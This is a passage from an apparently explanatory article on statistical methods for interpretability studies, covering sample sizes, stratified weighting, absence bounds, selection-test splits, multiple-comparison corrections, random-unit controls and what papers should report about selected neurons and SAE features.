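where $p$ is the true share. Nobody knows $p$ in advance, so the safe choice is 0.5, which requires the largest sample. For a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 384.2, or 385 units. A margin of 10 points takes only 97 units, and 2.5 points takes 1,537. Comparing two dictionaries is harder because both estimates contain error. With 385 units from each, the margin on the difference is about 7 points.

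These figures count units, not ratings: 39 features rated ten times each are much less informative than 390 features rated once.

A result from a sample of units applies only to the list that the researcher drew from, after any filtering. It also depends on the inputs and the experiment. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, argues that a paper should state which populations of inputs and interventions its claim covers. In one experiment, Asiaee simplified a digit-reading network by keeping 256 of the 512 neurons in a layer. Asiaee then replaced some of the kept neurons' activations with values from another image, in both the original and the simplified network, and checked whether the two networks gave the same answer. They agreed 99% of the time when each neuron had a 10% chance of replacement, and 69% when it had a 50% chance.

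### Reweighting a stratified sample

A stratified sample gives the right overall share only after reweighting:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat{p}_h$$

Here $N_h$ is the number of units in group $h$, $N$ is the total, and $\hat{p}_h$ is the share of the group's sample that passes. Suppose a researcher draws 130 features from each of three frequency bands:

| | Rare | Medium | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
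| Features in the dictionary | 12,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Features sampled | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| Share that pass | 40% | 60% | 80% |

The raw average is 60%, but the weighted share is

$$0.75 \times 0.40 + 0.1875 \times 0.60 + 0.0625 \times 0.80 \approx 46\%$$

The margin of error also needs the weights:

$$1.96\sqrt{\sum_h \left(\frac{N_h}{N}\right)^2 \frac{\hat{p}_h(1-\hat{p}_h)}{n_h}} \approx 6.5 \text{ points}$$

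where $n_h$ is the number of units sampled from group $h$. A simple random sample of 390 features would have a margin of 4.9 points, so stratifying has made the overall figure less precise. But the simple sample would contain only about 24 frequent features, too few to say much about them. Equal samples from each band are worth the cost if the researcher wants to compare the bands.

### Claims that something is absent

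If a share $p$ of units are of some kind, the chance that $n$ random draws miss them all is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of roughly

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Finding none in 385 draws is consistent with a rate of up to 0.8%, and excluding a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 draws. Even that may not be reassuring, because 0.1% of the live features in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary would be about 12,000.

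The bound assumes random draws and a test that detects every real case. If the test detects only half, ruling out a frequency of 0.1% takes about 6,000 draws. Ma and colleagues took their 248 reasoning candidates from the top of rankings, so their null result doesn't limit how common reasoning features could be in the rest of the dictionary.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked in 30 interpretability papers for a section stating the assumptions under which an experiment would single out one cause, and reported finding none. In a random sample, that result would put the share of papers with such a section below about 10%. But Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and they say their sample can't show how common the omission is. The two coders also worked only from titles, abstracts and basic details such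 as the venue, so they could hardly have noticed a section in the main text. A separate check of ten papers searched the main text and also found none.

### Selecting and testing on different inputs

Physicists who scan a wide range of masses for a new particle will probably find a promising bump somewhere by chance. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) treats this as one case of the general problem of using the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it, which neuroscientists call "double dipping". The oldest and simplest remedy is to split the data, choosing the hypothesis with one part and testing it with the other. This also removes the inflation from regression to the mean.

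*Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of the statistical methods, notes that splitting the data lets researchers choose however they like, including by browsing. Some of the data then goes unused in the final test. Other methods use all the data and correct for the selection mathematically, but they either need a precise description of how the researcher chose or give wider intervals. Interpretability researchers can usually split their data because more text is easy to get, with human ratings the main exception.

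How to split data between selecting features and evaluating them depends on which step is noisier. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) split 15 variants of its inputs this way. Reliability was 0.77 with three variants for selection, peaked at 0.80 with five, and fell to 0.68 with ten. With ten, different splits agreed more closely on which features to select, but only five variants remained for evaluation.

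Training an SAE is also a way of choosing units, so a careful design uses separate data to train the SAE, interpret its features and test those interpretations. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used 60% of its data to train SAEs on two small Pythia models, 20% to decide what each feature responds to, and 20% to test those interpretations by ablation. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) selected features on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on 1,755 others.

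A split between selection and test data can fail in two common ways. If both parts use the same sentence templates, as they might for the indirect object task, the test gives little evidence about other sentences. And if a researcher sees a disappointing result, changes the selection rule and tests again on the same data, the test data has become selection data.

### Correcting for the number of units screened

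If a researcher tests 16,384 features for a link with some concept and none of them is linked to it, about 819 will still pass at the usual 5% significance level. The Bonferroni correction divides that level by the number of tests, which here gives a threshold of about 0.000003.

That looks expensive, but the number of trials grows slowly. For a score between 0 and 1, one of Asiaee's formulas gives the number of trials per unit needed for a margin $\varepsilon$ when screening $K$ units:

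$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of any error. With a margin of 0.05 and a 5% chance of error, one unit takes 738 trials. Screening all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small takes 1,732 trials per head, and screening 16,384 features takes 2,679 per feature. Asiaee also offers intervals that remain valid when researchers check the results as they come in and stop early, which is another way to select a lucky result. A version that narrows when the scores vary little needed 10 to 30 times fewer trials in several experiments.

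*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) shows how much correcting for multiple comparisons can change a result. Knauer and Rodner searched the 2,304 neurons of TabPFN, a model for tabular data, for neurons that respond to one medical diagnosis. For each of four hospital prediction tasks, they picked the neuron-diagnosis pair that scored best on a combination of how highly the neuron ranked for that diagnosis and how much it favoured that diagnosis over others. By rank alone, all four pairs had p-values of about 0.003 or less. After a correction for every pair and both measures, only two remained significant.

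The neuron that ranked first among all 2,304 had a corrected p-value of 1.00. Some neuron has to rank first for each diagnosis, so ranking first is not evidence on its own. The uncorrected p-value for a first-ranked neuron is $1/N$, and the correction multiplies it by $2NC$, where $N$ is the number of neurons and $C$ the number of diagnoses. The product, $2C$, is always above 1, so the corrected p-value is always 1.00. Only the second measure could have made the neuron significant, so the p-value of 1.00 doesn't show that the neuron is unrelated to the diagnosis.

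Bonferroni guards against even one false positive, which is stricter than most searches need. The alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected units. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, did this for SAE features that might help to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Each feature got a synthetic copy with the same correlations but no link to the labels. A classifier then used both, and Enkhbayar kept features that beat their copies by a large enough margin. The number of copies that win by the same margin estimates how many of the kept features are false:

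$$\frac{1 + \text{copies that win by the margin}}{\text{features that win by the margin}} \leq 0.1$$

The method kept 129 features, so at most 11 copies can have won by that margin.

The guarantee holds only if the joint distribution of the activations is known. Enkhbayar approximated it with a bell curve, which fits poorly because activations are often zero and never negative. Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the features tested are noise or spurious correlations. That doesn't follow, because a feature can miss the cut-off if its link to sentiment is weak or if it represents something else. The 512 features tested were the most active of 32,768, so the percentages don't describe the whole dictionary. Enkhbayar acknowledges that selecting features by activity may miss rare but important ones.

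### Random units put through the same selection

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions because they had deliberately not corrected for multiple tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar experiment on a randomly initialised BERT. Several of its activation patterns correlated with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences at the 5% level, and a simple classifier could partly read the sentiment from its activations. Correcting for multiple tests would probably remove the correlations. The classifier's result is real, because even random weights preserve information about the words, so the useful measure is how much better a classifier does on a trained network.

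The same idea works for a ranked list. A researcher can shuffle the labels, repeat the entire search, and record the best score any unit reaches. The top unit's score on the real labels should be higher than nearly all of these shuffled best scores. If it is higher than all $B$ of them, the p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 shuffles are enough to get below 5%. No further correction is necessary, because each shuffled score is also the best of thousands. Testing 1,000 units one by one with a Bonferroni correction would take about 20,000 shuffles.

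From each of four SAEs, *Null Controls* took the 150 features most strongly associated with a particular next token. It counted an association as supported if ablating the feature hurt predictions of that token clearly more than other predictions. Among the 405 features with a matched control, 45% passed this test. The controls, which had similar activity and were tested on the same tokens, passed 0.5% of the time.

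These controls show that a strong association is informative, but they weren't selected for ranking highest, so they can't show how strong an association luck alone would produce. To test this, the paper used 16 fake features, such as random directions, and all 16 fell below its threshold. With so few fakes, the true share that would pass could still be as high as 17%, if they had been a random sample. Each fake was also a single attempt rather than the best of thousands, as the real features were.

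### What a larger sample cannot fix

No sample includes units that the dictionary never learned. Lin and Liu cite an experiment by Leask and colleagues in which a smaller SAE lacked about a third of the features found in a larger one trained on the same data.

A larger sample also can't correct a faulty test. Suppose 30% of features are interpretable, and an AI judge passes 90% of these and 20% of the others. The judge will pass

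$$0.30 \times 0.90 + 0.70 \times 0.20 = 41\%$$

and more features will only make the 41% more precise. If the researcher measures the two pass rates on features with known meanings, the true share is easy to recover: (0.41 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.30.

The most common mismatch is to select units by their activations and then make claims about their effects. Guo and colleagues prove that the first generally doesn't determine the second. Let $F(\mathbf{x})$ be a model's output given activations $\mathbf{x}$, and take a direction $\boldsymbol{\zeta}$ that is perpendicular to every difference between the activations on ordinary prompts. A second model could have the output

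$$F(\mathbf{x}) + \boldsymbol{\zeta} \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}_1)$$

where $\mathbf{x}_1$ is one of the observed activations. The extra term is zero on every ordinary prompt, so all correlations are the same for both models. But steering by $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ adds $\boldsymbol{\zeta} \cdot \boldsymbol{\Delta}$ to the effect, which could be any number if the steering moves the activations in a new direction.

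Guo and colleagues found that predictions from the model's gradients got the direction of an ablation's effect right in 91–97% of cases, while predictions from a regression on ordinary prompts did so in only 17–35%. The regression may do worse than a coin toss because it uses only the last token, so it predicts no change for a feature that is active only on earlier tokens. Researchers who want units with large effects should therefore rank them by estimated effect, then confirm the effect on new prompts.

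Rare units pose a different problem. A deliberate search is more likely to find them than a random draw, and it doesn't have to spoil the estimate of how common they are. Asiaee shows how to concentrate on likely failures when choosing interventions, then weight each result by

$$w = \frac{\text{chance of selection under the target distribution}}{\text{chance of selection in the search}}$$

The same arithmetic works for units. Suppose a keyword search flags 2% of a dictionary's features, and a researcher draws half of a sample of 400 from the flagged features and half from the whole dictionary. If 40% of flagged features and 1% of the others are relevant to safety, the sample will contain about 84 relevant features, compared with about 7 in a plain random sample. The raw rate of 21% is far higher than the rate in the whole dictionary. Flagged features make up 51% of the sample but only 2%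 of the dictionary, so each gets a weight of 0.02 / 0.51 ≈ 0.04, while each of the others gets 0.98 / 0.49 = 2. The weighted rate is 1.8%, which matches the dictionary.

A targeted search is less efficient than an untargeted one when failures are rare and the aim is to confirm a good average. In one of Asiaee's tests, confirming that a simplified network agreed with the original at least 90% of the time took 131 trials with a targeted search and 64 without one.

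### What to report

Researchers disagree about how much a paper must state. Joshi and colleagues want papers to express interpretability claims in terms of causal inference and to specify the exact quantity of interest and the explanations that the evidence can't tell apart. Lin and Liu would let researchers use any causal framework, as long as they name their assumptions, test at least one and explain what would change if it failed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks for uncertainty estimates, random baselines and, when several explanations fit equally well, the whole set of them, but it exempts exploratory work. Hu and colleagues prefer repeated inquiry to a fixed checklist, because the choice of neurons, features or circuits is a hypothesis that later evidence may overturn.

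Some researchers prefer to judge interpretability by whether it helps with practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task justifies expecting success elsewhere only if it rules out explanations that would fail there. This matters most for safety, where the situations of concern may differ from any test.

A claim about what share of features have accurate descriptions needs only a clear account of the sample and the test, not a causal framework. A claim about what a circuit does needs more, and Lin and Liu's minimum seems reasonable for it. Asiaee says that the statistical method makes estimates reliable but can't establish that a proposed mechanism captures the causal structure.

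| Claim | Adequate sample | Common error |
|---|---|---|
| A unit of this kind exists | One unit, tested on new inputs | Calling it typical, or the only one |
| A certain share of units are like this | About 385 random units, for a 5-point margin | Ignoring units that a filter removed |
| Rare and frequent units differ | A random sample from each group | Using the raw average as the overall share |
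| Fewer than 0.1% of units are like this | About 3,000 random units with no cases | Using a test that misses real cases |
| These units respond most to a concept | Top-ranked units, tested on new inputs | Reporting the scores that produced the ranking |
| These units affect a behaviour | Units ablated on new inputs, with matched controls | Inferring effects from activations |

A paper that studies selected units should report:

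- the population that the claim covers, and the list of units the researchers drew from
- each filter, and how many units it removed
- the selection rule, along with any rules the researchers tried and dropped
- how many units they screened, tested and described
- which inputs they used for selection and which for testing
- the margin of error, and any weights or corrections for multiple tests
- how random units scored after the same selection
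- how the test performed on units with known meanings
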